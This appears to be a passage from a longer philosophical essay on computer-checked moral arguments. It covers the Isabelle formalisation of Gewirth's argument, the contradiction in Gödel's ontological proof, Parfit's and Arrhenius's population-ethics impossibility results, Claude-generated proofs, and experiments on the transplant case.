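Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote the argument out for the proof assistant Isabelle. The original theorem is that every agent, from its own standpoint, has to claim the right for itself. The next April they added a proof of a stronger theorem, that every agent has to grant the right to all agents. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, report that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. They explain that they chose Gewirth's theory to show that software can handle a complicated ethical argument, and that they are not defending the theory.

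Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first needed a logic for the word "ought". Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) point out in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* that obligation is harder to formalise than it looks, and that attempts often lead to paradoxes. For example, Agnes ought to keep her promise, and if she breaks it she ought to apologise. In some simple logics of obligation, a few sentences of this kind produce a contradiction once she has broken the promise. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a logic designed to avoid this problem, but anyone who thinks that logic is wrong about "ought" can object to the proof without disputing Gewirth's premises.

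They also found that Gewirth's stated premises were not enough. One premise they added is that being an agent is essential to every agent. In their annotated Isabelle file, *GewirthArgument*, they derive from this that anyone who is an agent from her own perspective is also one from everybody else's. The premise is open to doubt, because a woman who now acts purposefully could have suffered a brain injury at birth that prevented her from ever doing so.

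Another added premise connects what is good with what ought to be. Roughly, what an agent necessarily finds good, it ought to pursue. In a simplified notation,

◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ)),

which means that if φ is possible, then φ ought to be the case, given that agent a necessarily regards φ as good. Philosophers often cite David Hume for the point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. This premise is the bridge that Gewirth's argument needs. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest implicit premise they could find. It covers only what an agent finds good almost by definition, so a glutton's love of cake creates no obligation to provide cake. Dropping the word "necessarily" would make the premise much stronger and, they say, the proof less credible.

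They also had to change Kant's principle that "ought implies can", according to which nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Their version is that what ought to be ought also to be possible, or

Oφ → O◇φ.

If Agnes ought to have her freedom, then it ought to be possible for her to have it. This is closer to what Gewirth wrote, since he held that someone who ought to do a thing ought to be free to do it.

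Under another premise, somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is impossible in the circumstances. The proof uses this premise to get from "it ought to be possible for Agnes to have freedom and well-being" to "nobody ought to interfere with them", which is what having the right means. Taken literally, the premise fails for a climber trapped alone under a rockfall, who can't have her freedom even though nobody is interfering with her. A better definition of interference might repair the proof, but somebody would have to write it and run the software again.

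Isabelle confirms that the conclusion follows from all these premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used Nitpick, a program that looks for a small imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true. It found one with a single individual and two possible worlds. At least two worlds are necessary because the axioms require that the individual could have freedom and well-being and could also lack them.

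The axioms are all true in this imaginary situation, so they do not contradict each other. This matters because anything follows from contradictory axioms. But consistency is much weaker than truth. For example, "every lie is wrong" and "no lie is wrong" are each consistent. The imaginary world also has only one inhabitant, so we can learn little from it about whether people should respect one another's rights.

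With the computer-checked proof, anyone who rejects Gewirth's conclusion has a complete list of the premises and knows that she must reject one of them or the logic. This is a clear advantage over a conversation with Socrates, in which Callicles suspected that something was wrong but could not say what.

### Objections and Beyleveld's replies

The main objection to Gewirth, which Bernard Williams made in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, is that Agnes has no reason to care about Brian's right. She claims her own right because she needs freedom and well-being, but she does not need Brian to have them. A chess player has to want to keep her queen, and she knows that her opponent wants to keep his, but she doesn't have to think it would be wrong for either of them to take the other's.

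Beyleveld replies in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that Agnes infers Brian's right from a principle she must accept to understand what being an agent is, not from her own needs. The principle is that whoever pursues an end ought to pursue the necessary means to it or give up the end. Her needs determine what she has a right *to*. She has to claim the right because she is an agent, and the same is true of Brian.

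The computer check cannot settle whether Williams or Beyleveld is right, because the premise about goodness already assumes most of what they disagree about. In the Isabelle version, "ought" applies to a state of affairs, such as Agnes being free, with no way to specify whose reasons support it. So if Agnes necessarily regards her freedom as good, she ought to have it, from Brian's perspective as well as her own. A follower of Williams would say that Agnes's need for freedom gives her a reason to protect it, and would ask why that need also gives Brian a reason.

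Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the proof generalises from "I" to everyone by logic alone, without a universal moral principle. They are right about the last step, which holds for any agent because the proof uses nothing particular to Agnes. But before that step, the derivation has already used an "ought" that isn't tied to any particular agent.

Beyleveld attributes to J. Scheuermann the objection that "Agnes is an agent" can mean either that she is one of the many beings who act for purposes or that she is the particular agent who values Agnes's purposes. If she claims her right as that particular agent, Brian does not qualify for it. Beyleveld answers that she cannot understand herself as that particular agent without understanding herself as an agent.

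That seems true, but it may not be enough. Anyone who is Tom's mother is a mother, but her reason for looking after Tom is that she is *his* mother, and that doesn't give her the same reason to look after every child.

Andrew Chitty grants that Agnes must extend her reasoning to Brian, but thinks she may have to conclude only that Brian's freedom deserves protection as far as her own will requires. Beyleveld replies that this would follow only if she claimed her right for the sake of her own needs. He argues that her claim rests on her understanding of what an agent is, so she has to recognise Brian as the authority over his freedom, just as she is over hers. This answer works only if Beyleveld's reply to Williams does.

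David Enoch's objection applies even if every step of the proof is correct. He asks why someone who rejects the principle should care if she has misunderstood what it is to be an agent, unless she has an independent reason to value being one. Beyleveld thinks that she cannot coherently ask this, because she would be claiming to have attitudes that move her to act while implying that she is not an agent. He also thinks that anyone who asks it is assuming that all reasons depend on what a person happens to want. But a burglar who learns that his attitudes are incoherent may be content to leave them that way, and Beyleveld's reply gives him no reason to change them beyond the incoherence itself.

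Enoch's question matters for AI safety. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose making AI systems safe by relying on Gewirth's principle, because they think an AI system's values may drift while its rationality can only increase. Their plan works only if Gewirth's argument is sound and a rational system would act on it, and checking the proof in Isabelle has not confirmed either.

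Beyleveld himself says the argument needs more than logic, because the "oughts" in it are not true by definition and denying them is not a contradiction in the ordinary sense. He thinks people must accept them to understand themselves as agents, which is a philosophical claim that no proof assistant can check.

### The contradiction in Gödel's argument

The Gewirth proof needed some repairs, but a similar check found a much more serious mistake in a proof by Kurt Gödel, one of the greatest logicians of the twentieth century. In 1970 Gödel sketched a proof that God exists, and philosophers and logicians discussed it for decades. In 2013 LEO-II, a program that searches for proofs by itself, found that Gödel's axioms contradicted each other.

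The argument is about "positive" properties, which Gödel left undefined. He assumed that for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and that anything a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. It follows that no positive property is impossible. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, implies every property, including its own negation, because nothing could have the impossible property while lacking another. So if an impossible property were positive, its negation would be positive too, which contradicts the first assumption.

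Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies every property the thing has. He forgot to require that the thing have this property. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so that property implies every other, and by his definition it is an essence of everything.

Gödel then defined a thing as having necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence. So a thing could exist necessarily only if something had to be different from itself. Nothing can be, so necessary existence is an impossible property. But one of his axioms is that necessary existence is positive, and no positive property is impossible.

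The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument requires a thing to have its own essence, which blocks the contradiction. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, notes that Gödel included this requirement in an earlier draft.

The mistake fits the claim, made in the debate over Wentworth's post, that people usually recognise a hidden flaw once someone points it out. Expert readers missed this one for 43 years, but a patient reader can follow the explanation in a few minutes without taking a view about God. A program could find the same kind of mistake in a moral argument, and Parent and Benzmüller have since encoded Derek Parfit's paradox about population size in Isabelle.

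Benzmüller also describes how a proof that the software accepts can mislead. Gödel's argument uses a logic of possibility and necessity, which researchers translate into Isabelle's more powerful logic. A proof may then use ideas that the original logic cannot express, such as "being in this particular possible world". Its conclusion holds in the translation but may not hold in the original. Benzmüller checked 427 results from his earlier work with Scott, and 313 of the proofs passed unchanged when he tested them for this problem. The other 114 proofs failed, but each of those results had another proof that passed.

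Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the same kind of translation for Gewirth's argument. Anyone who relies on their proof therefore has to trust both that the premises are true and that the formal sentences mean what Gewirth meant.

### Axioms in mathematics and premises in ethics

Mathematicians rely on unproved premises, as moral philosophers do, so this reliance is no reason to think that only mathematicians can verify their results. Most mathematicians, for example, accept the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. This seems obvious for three boxes of marbles, but less obvious for infinitely many sets when no rule determines which member to take.

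In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls, each the same size as the original. Most mathematicians keep the axiom and accept this strange result, much as Kant kept his premise about lying, though someone could instead take the result as a counterexample to the axiom. Lean has a version of the axiom built in and can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe them.

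The continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, is harder to settle. Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either (assuming the axioms are consistent). A proof assistant could accept both proofs that use the hypothesis and proofs that use its negation. Some set theorists look for new axioms that would decide it, and judge the candidates by how plausible they seem and what follows from them, much as moral philosophers judge principles.

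In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argues that mathematicians have not proved their axioms any more than moral philosophers have proved their first principles, that not all axioms are obvious, and that experts disagree about some of them. If the lack of proof or agreement ruled out moral knowledge, it would threaten mathematical knowledge too. This seems right, although professional philosophers disagree about far more of ethics than mathematicians do about mathematics.

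Clarke-Doane does think the two fields differ in another way, which he illustrates with geometry. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any given point off the line, whereas in hyperbolic geometry infinitely many do. Pure mathematicians don't have to decide which geometry is true, because each is true of its own kind of space. They could treat set theory with and without the axiom of choice in the same way. A mathematician can therefore be satisfied with "if these axioms are true, then so is this theorem".

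Someone deciding how to act can't stop there. Suppose the householder in Kant's example learns that lying to the murderer is wrong under one consistent set of moral principles and permissible under another. Even if she knew everything about both systems, with computer-checked proofs, she would still have to decide what to tell the murderer.

Engineers also act on mathematics, but their calculations hardly ever depend on the disputed axioms, and they can test a bridge before opening it. The householder can't test her answer before acting on it. Conditional proofs could still help her a little, because if every set of principles she takes seriously implies that she may lie, she doesn't have to choose between them. Otherwise she has to judge which premises are true, or at least how likely each is, and act on that.

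Gewirth hoped to spare her this by using only premises that nobody who acts could reject. But the computer-checked version has a premise about interference that anyone who thinks of the climber under the rockfall can reject and go on acting as before.

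## An inconsistency in beliefs about population size

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) gave the best-known argument in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Readers can check the argument without a computer. Gewirth had tried to prove a moral principle, whereas Parfit used simple arithmetic to show that several beliefs most people hold seem to contradict one another.

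### The mere addition paradox

Suppose numbers can measure welfare, meaning how good a person's life is for them. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 1 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is excellent. Population A has 1,000 people at 100. Population A+ has the same 1,000 people, still at 100, and 1,000 more at 40. The extra people have lives worth living, and nobody is worse off because of them. Population B has 2,000 people, all at 75.

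| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 40 | 140,000 | 70 |
| B | 2,000 at 75 | 150,000 | 75 |

A+ does not seem worse than A, since it only adds people with worthwhile lives. B seems better than A+, because it has higher total and average well-being, and no inequality. So B seems better than A, although everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A.

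The same step can start from B. Add 2,000 people at 30, then level everyone to 56.25. Each step doubles the population and multiplies its welfare by 0.75, so after 16 steps there are

1,000 × 2¹⁶ = 65,536,000 people at 100 × 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 1.

If every step is an improvement, the last population, Z, with about 65.5 million lives that are barely worth living, is better than a population with 1,000 excellent ones. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

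The beliefs that seem to clash are these:

(1) Adding people with worthwhile lives, without affecting anyone else, does not make things worse.

(2) B is better than A+, and the same is true at each later step.

(3) "Better than" is transitive, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.

(4) Z is not better than A.

Someone with a calculator can check all this in a few minutes. Yet philosophers had written about the value of happiness for more than two thousand years before anyone published the argument. Henry Sidgwick noticed in 1874 that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness should sometimes prefer a larger and less happy population. Opponents of total utilitarianism could take this as a reason to reject it, but Parfit's steps don't assume that only the total matters. Arrhenius and Andersson argue in *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2022) that the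 conclusion is a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all.

Finding this clash is therefore harder than checking it, by about as much as in some parts of mathematics. But the quick check misses that the argument treats belief (1), that A+ is not worse than A, as if it meant that A+ is at least as good as A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the step to B requires full comparability, the assumption that of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.

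Someone might think that being a surgeon is neither better nor worse than being a violinist, and that a small rise in surgeons' pay would not make surgery the better career. She can't then think the two careers are exactly equally good, because if they were, the rise would make surgery better. If A and A+ are also neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly equally good, B can be better than A+ without being better than A. The four beliefs are therefore inconsistent only when combined with a fifth, about comparability, so a reader who immediately agreed that the four clash did so a little too quickly.

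### Arrhenius's theorems

Philosophers have since looked for clashes between beliefs that are harder to give up. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six impossibility theorems, each showing that several attractive principles about populations cannot all be true. *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) presents an early one, which shows that anyone who ranks populations by welfare and accepts three reasonable conditions must also accept at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions.

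The proofs can be hard going. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, rewrote all six in a simpler notation in 2016, and his version of the second takes only three lines. It can start from the same 1,000 people at 100:

(a) Raise all of them to 101 and add any number of people at 1. This does not make things worse.

(b) If there are enough extra people, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2.

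(c) It is better still for everyone to be at 3.

If C is the number of extra people, and C⟨1⟩ means C people at level 1, the argument is

1,000⟨100⟩ ≼ 1,000⟨101⟩ + C⟨1⟩ ≼ (1,000 + C)⟨2⟩ ≺ (1,000 + C)⟨3⟩,

where ≼ means that the population on the right is at least as good, and ≺ means that it is better. The result is again the repugnant conclusion, since lives at 3 are barely worth living.

These premises are weaker than Parfit's. Someone who doubts that mere addition is harmless may hesitate to object to step (a), because everyone who was already there gains. Step (b) requires only that *some* number of extra people is enough. Levelling takes 1,000 × 99 = 99,000 units of welfare from the original people and gives each extra person one unit, so 99,000 extra people are enough for anyone who cares only about the total. Someone who cares more about excellent lives can require a trillion, and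 the proof still works.

The second theorem also uses no totals or averages, so the numbers only have to rank lives. Parfit's claim that B has a higher average than A+ assumes that we can compare the sizes of gains and losses, as we compare differences in temperature. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius mentions a theorist who hoped to escape the paradox by denying that assumption, and offers a theorem that needs much weaker assumptions about measurement.

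Incomparability doesn't help as much here either. Someone who thinks the two populations in step (a) are incomparable can avoid saying that the enormous population at 3 is better than the 1,000 excellent lives, but she can't say that the excellent lives are better, or even equally good. If they were, they would also be better than the mixed population in (a), which she has denied. Yet most people who find the conclusion repugnant think the excellent lives are plainly better.

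She might instead reject step (b), holding that no number of gains from 1 to 2 could make up for dropping people from 101 to 2. Thomas points out that the step is more plausible if welfare comes in very small differences, like the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate. Arrhenius uses this in a principle he calls Non-Elitism. Roughly, a person may drop by one such difference if this brings enough worse-off people up to her new level. Applying the principle repeatedly gives step (b). To reject step (b), someone has to hold either that at some point on the way down, one person's gram of chocolate outweighs large gains to any number of worse-off people, or that no series of small steps connects excellent lives to poor ones.

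Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, also has a theorem aimed at people who accept the repugnant conclusion. It concerns what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, where the larger population also includes people who suffer terribly. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare has to accept this too, because a thousand people at −100 and 300,000 people at 1 have a total of 200,000, twice the total of A. Arrhenius thinks even a person who accepted Z could reject this, because she might give more weight to suffering than to happiness.

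One condition of the theorem is slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The others are Non-Elitism and three more principles that look almost impossible to deny:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
- Raising enough people from barely worthwhile lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one other person.
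- For some number of terrible lives, adding any number of good lives instead would be at least as good.

Arrhenius thought he had proved that nobody can satisfy all five. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could repair it only by weakening the conclusion. Both versions of the conclusion concern adding lives to an existing population. Arrhenius had claimed that for one such population, adding excellent lives would be worse than adding terrible lives and enough barely worthwhile ones, however many terrible lives there were and however bad. In Thomas's version, the existing population may have to be different for different numbers of terrible lives. He thinks his version is not much less repugnant, but adds that the difference is not easy to understand.

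The theorems become harder to check as their premises become easier to accept. Parfit's three populations are easy to follow, but Arrhenius had published versions of his favoured theorem in 2009 and 2011 before Thomas corrected it. The exact conditions are also long, complex statements about "any welfare level" and "some number of lives", which makes it difficult to have intuitions about them.

### Which belief to give up

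As in Vlastos's problem about Socrates, proving that beliefs conflict does not show which one is false. Philosophers have given up each of the beliefs in Parfit's argument. Larry Temkin and others have questioned transitivity. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept the repugnant conclusion. Others deny that adding worthwhile lives is always harmless. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, lists further responses, including the views that some excellent lives are worth more than any number of barely worthwhile ones and that no life has positive welfare. It adds that these theories often avoid the repugnant conclusion but have other counterintuitive results.

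For example, an average utilitarian thinks the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. She can say that A+ is worse than A, because the average falls from 100 to 70. But if she had to add either those 1,000 people at 40 or 10 people in agony at −100, she would add the people in agony, because the average would fall only to about 98.

On another theory, adding a life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 50. Each person at 40 then counts as −10, so adding 1,000 of them counts as −10,000. The 10 people in agony count as −150 each, or −1,500 in total, so adding them is again the better choice.

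Giving up transitivity creates a different problem. Someone who thinks that A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A should be willing to pay a little to move from A+ to B, and a little more to move from B to A. She would then have no objection to exchanging A for A+, which would return her to where she started with less money.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) prefers to treat some populations as incomparable. He argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a goal that ranks every outcome, partly because there is no consensus about which belief to abandon. He also proves that leaving only one comparison open is never enough. If A+ is at least as good as A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A by transitivity. Someone who wants to call A and B incomparable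 must therefore leave a second comparison open, such as the one between A and A+.

Simon Knutsson doubts that population ethics is as hard as this suggests. He thinks people disagree about whether its theories are satisfactory mainly because they start from different intuitions and background ideas. Some believe that one person's happiness can counterbalance another's suffering and that a satisfactory theory has to allow this. He gives Arrhenius's theorems as an example. A reader who doesn't believe this can accept that a proof is valid without giving up anything she cared about.

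The inconsistency limits how confident readers can be if they do hold all the beliefs. Leaving comparability aside, if four claims cannot all be true, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%. For someone who is 95% sure of each belief, these probabilities add up to only 20%, so she has to become much less sure of at least one. If she is certain of transitivity, she can be at most 67% sure of the other three on average. She can work this out without any idea which belief is false.

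Arrhenius has raised the more general worry that if beliefs philosophers have examined so carefully contradict each other, perhaps no moral intuition is reliable. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, compares this with discovering that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 are inconsistent, which would make people distrust arithmetic. He contrasts that case with a lottery that has a trillion tickets and one winner, where "this ticket will lose" is an excellent guess about each ticket even though the guesses cannot all be true. Moberger concludes that the theorems do not support general scepticism about ethics. Also, if one belief in an inconsistent set rests on different grounds from the others and is less compelling, we can drop it without doubting the rest.

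### The statement of 2021

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement, which is unusual in philosophy. Its 29 authors, most of them philosophers or economists, include Tännsjö but not Arrhenius. They do not say whether the repugnant conclusion is true, but they agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They also agree that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

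They also have different reasons for these claims. Some read the impossibility theorems as strong arguments for the conclusion. Others point out that the much larger population could probably never exist, so theories that differ about it may have the same implications for every real decision. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the question to make sense.

Some of the authors also argue that avoiding the conclusion is harder than it looks, because even average utilitarianism has a version of it when new people join an existing population. Suppose a million people have already lived at welfare level 0. Adding 1,000 people at level 100 raises the average to about 0.1, but adding 10 million people at level 1 raises it to about 0.9, so an average utilitarian has to prefer adding the 10 million.

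Another of their arguments is that the intuition against Z is unreliable. People can't easily imagine very large numbers, they may picture themselves among the people and prefer to be in A, and they may think of a life barely worth living as a bad one. We could test this by asking whether the intuition changes when Z has a thousand times as many people. If it doesn't, a critic can say it is insensitive to the numbers. But people who reject the repugnant conclusion think no number would be enough, so they would also expect the intuition to stay the same, and the result wouldn't show whether it should have changed.

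Parfit came to regard part of his earlier reasoning as a mistake. Zuber and colleagues quote his later view that "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible." That seems too strong if it means that an implausible conclusion never counts against an argument. People who think the householder may lie to the murderer reject Kant's premise because its conclusion is implausible, and few would call them unreasonable.

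The statement is good evidence that many experts no longer treat the repugnant conclusion as a decisive counterexample. Their acceptance of this view does not verify it, and they still disagree about which belief is false.

### Weakening transitivity by computer

Some philosophers think giving up transitivity is too radical. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, used Isabelle to test whether a weaker principle could replace it. They encoded three claims: that A is better than B, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that B is better than A+. The software proved that these claims are inconsistent if betterness between possible worlds is transitive and every pair of worlds is comparable. Without transitivity, it found a consistent example with three worlds.

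They then tried weaker principles. Acyclicity forbids only circles in which each thing is better than the next. It removes the clash because it allows A to be better than B, and B better than A+, while A+ and A are equally good. The tie between A+ and A means this isn't a forbidden circle.

This escape depends heavily on the tie. If the original 1,000 people in A+ were at 101, as in Arrhenius's second theorem, many would say that A+ is better than A, and acyclicity would rule out the resulting circle.

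Quasi-transitivity is a stronger principle, on which "better than" is transitive but "equally good" may not be. If each population were a single possible world, the inconsistency would remain, because A being better than B and B being better than A+ would make A better than A+, contrary to the second claim. In Parent and Benzmüller's system, however, "population A exists" can be true in several worlds that differ in other ways. Population A counts as at least as good as B if A exists in some of the best worlds that contain either of them. Comparisons between populations can then fail to be transitive even when strict betterness between worlds is transitive, so the inconsistency disappears.

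The inconsistency remains under the interval order condition, which allows for differences too small to notice. Two cups of coffee may seem equally sweet if one has a single extra grain of sugar, but in a long row where each cup has one more grain than the last, the final cup is much sweeter than the first. We can picture each option as a range on a scale, with one option better than another exactly when its whole range is higher. If A's range is above B's, and B's is above that of A+, then A's is above that of A+, so A+ cannot be at least as good as A.

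The results also depend on the definition of "best", and Parent and Benzmüller tried three. Acyclicity removed the clash under all three, and the interval order condition removed it under none. Quasi-transitivity removed it under two. Under the third, which counts a world as best if no other is better, quasi-transitivity removes the clash only if there are infinitely many worlds. The software could prove this limitation only for up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand.

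Isabelle can show that acyclicity is weak enough to avoid the inconsistency, but it can't show that betterness is acyclic rather than transitive. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more persuasive or less.

### Three proofs by Claude

Arrhenius's and Parfit's arguments use less mathematics than many undergraduate exercises. The hard part is finding premises that people believe but that conflict. Michael Dickens, who had written a proof about charity and population ethics, thought AI systems might be good at this because they can try many combinations quickly. In a small test, he asked Anthropic's model Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions, giving it different guidance each time. He checked the results only briefly, and they seemed correct.

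The first proof showed that a person cannot escape Arrhenius's theorem by being uncertain which moral theory is true. Dickens found this somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious. Philosophers had already asked a similar question about uncertain outcomes. *Population Ethics under Risk* discusses the hope that dropping the assumption of certainty might avoid the impossibility results.

The second proof concerned a theory on which both total welfare and reducing individuals' most serious complaints matter. Claude concluded that such a theory either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. Dickens thought this uninteresting because the result came entirely from how Claude had defined reducing complaints and didn't depend on the part about welfare.

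The third was that no AI agent could satisfy five reasonable conditions for good behaviour. Dickens recognised it as a trivial case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen showed that no rule for making social choices can always respect unanimous preferences and also let people decide certain private matters for themselves, which means that no AI agent can do both.

A commenter who looked at the proofs more closely was harsher. The first proof never used one of its axioms, "Agreement". Claude had come close to admitting this, then defended the axiom, and finally conceded that the impossibility result held without it. In the second proof, an axiom about populations that differ by a "bounded amount" seemed to apply to every pair of populations, and its formal statement contained an "e.g.".

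An unused axiom does not make a proof invalid, because a conclusion that follows without Agreement also follows with it. But a reader who disliked Agreement might wrongly think that she could avoid the conclusion by rejecting that axiom. Software can catch this kind of fault. Sledgehammer, the tool that searches for proofs in Isabelle, lists the premises used in each proof it finds, and an unused axiom would be missing from the list.

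A proof assistant would not have caught the problems Dickens found. It would, for example, accept a special case of Sen's theorem as readily as the original. Dickens had to know Sen's work to see that the third proof was uninteresting, and he had to notice that the second proof's definition already contained the result. Claude pointed out both problems without further prompting, which suggests that a model could at least filter out the weakest candidates. Neither check requires a view about what is morally right. But a theorem matters most when people believe its premises and care which one they give up, and assessing that requires moral judgement.

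One person's verdicts on three proofs are weak evidence of what AI systems can do. The commenter suspected that a model given more time to reason would do better, though probably not by much. Models have since become far stronger at mathematics, so a newer one might leave no axioms unused, but it would not necessarily choose better premises. Buzzard thought most of the OpenAI manuscripts he looked at were irrelevant, even though number theorists know much more clearly than moral philosophers which results they are waiting for.

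## Arguments and counterexamples put before ordinary people

Most people have no opinion about Arrhenius's principles until somebody explains them, but nearly everyone reacts at once to the transplant case. A surgeon has five patients who will each die without a new organ. During a routine operation on a sixth, otherwise healthy patient, she realises that his organs would suit all five. If she cuts his main artery, he will die and she can save the others. Otherwise he will live and they will die. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, used this version to study how steady people's moral judgments are.

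### A counterexample to saving the most lives

The case is a counterexample to the principle that people should always do whatever saves the most lives. If P is the principle, F is the facts of the story, and K is the claim that the surgeon should kill her patient, then

P, F ⊢ K, and so F, not-K ⊢ not-P.

The principle and the facts together imply that she should kill him. So if she shouldn't, and the facts are as the story describes them, the principle is false.

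Checking this takes a few seconds. Whoever invents the story can stipulate the facts, so the checker doesn't have to investigate them. One case is enough to refute the principle because it says "always", though it would not refute the principle that people should *usually* save the most lives. But the checker has to supply not-K herself, and her only support for it is her intuition that the killing would be wrong. Someone without that intuition has no reason yet to give up the principle.

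A defender of the principle can also question the facts of the case. If surgeons killed patients for their organs, people would stay away from hospitals, and more might die in the long run. The critic can reply by stipulating that nobody will ever find out about the killing. But no real surgeon could be sure of that, and an intuition formed in ordinary life may still reflect the risk even when the story rules it out.

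The case doesn't show what the right principle is. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, although there too one person dies and five are saved. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what distinguishes the two cases. It is much easier to see that the principle about saving the most lives goes wrong than to find a principle that gets both cases right.

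### Whether to trust the intuition

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, can reply that the intuition is unreliable. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that humans evolved a strong emotional reaction against harming others at close range, such as by hitting or strangling, because our ancestors could harm one another only in this way. He argued that this explains why people find some killings more repellent than others. Singer thinks the distance between killer and victim makes no moral difference, so we should discount the reaction.

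The psychologist Joshua Greene makes a similar reply, based on a theory about how people reach these verdicts. As Patil (2021) describes the theory, a fast, emotional process leads people to reject acts such as the surgeon's, while slow, effortful reasoning leads them to favour saving more people. Greene compares the fast process to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar situations but less well in unfamiliar ones. Patil points out that the two processes are independent on this theory. So someone might approve of the killing because she has reasoned carefully, or just because harming people bothers her less than others.

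Even if Singer and Greene are right about where the intuition comes from, this would not show that the surgeon should kill her patient. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* explains that this kind of argument attacks a person's justification for a belief, and that its conclusion is that the person should suspend judgment. The transplant case would then no longer count against the principle, but the principle would still need support of its own.

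That support also seems to come from intuitions, such as the intuition that everyone's life matters equally. If evolution makes one moral intuition suspect, it may make this one suspect too. Singer answers that evolution is unlikely to have favoured equal concern for strangers, so reason better explains why people believe in it. Some philosophers go further and hold that general principles can be self-evident but judgments about particular cases cannot (Lerner 2013), which would allow a principle to override the intuition about the surgeon.

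In 2009 the philosopher Selim Berker objected that the psychology contributes very little to these arguments. Evidence about brains or evolution can show that people respond to how close a killer is to the victim. To conclude that they are mistaken, we must also judge that closeness is morally irrelevant, and that judgment is itself a moral intuition. Berker seems right. Singer's explanation may not fit the transplant case very well either, since most people would probably still object if the surgeon could kill her patient by pressing a button in another building.

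Walter Sinnott-Armstrong worries more broadly that people's moral beliefs are wrong so often that each one needs confirmation from something else. On this view, nobody could reject the principle because of the transplant intuition alone. Hermann (2017) disputes the argument. Any moral belief used as confirmation would also need to be confirmed, so a checker who accepted this requirement could find it hard to begin checking.

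### What happened when people read the case

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether the transplant case changes people's opinion of the principle. They recruited 195 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and asked each to judge six short stories. The last story was the transplant case for one group, while the control group instead read a story with no moral content.

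Everyone then used a slider to show how far they agreed with six statements, and the computer recorded each answer as a number from 0 to 100. The slider had no marks, so that participants would find it hard to remember and repeat their answers. The first statement was the principle that, when lives are at stake, people should do "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible, with no exceptions. About six hours later, 67 of the participants came back and rated this principle again.

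People who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the control group did. Among those who came back, the gap was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the first gap would mean that a random member of the control group had about a 71% chance of rating the principle higher than a random reader of the transplant case, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

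In a second experiment, with a final sample of 117 people, Horne and colleagues calculated this chance directly. It was about 82% immediately and 80% after the delay. In two added groups who rated the principle only after the delay, it was 67%. People therefore seem to have revised their opinion without anyone asking them about it, and to have kept the new one for at least an afternoon.

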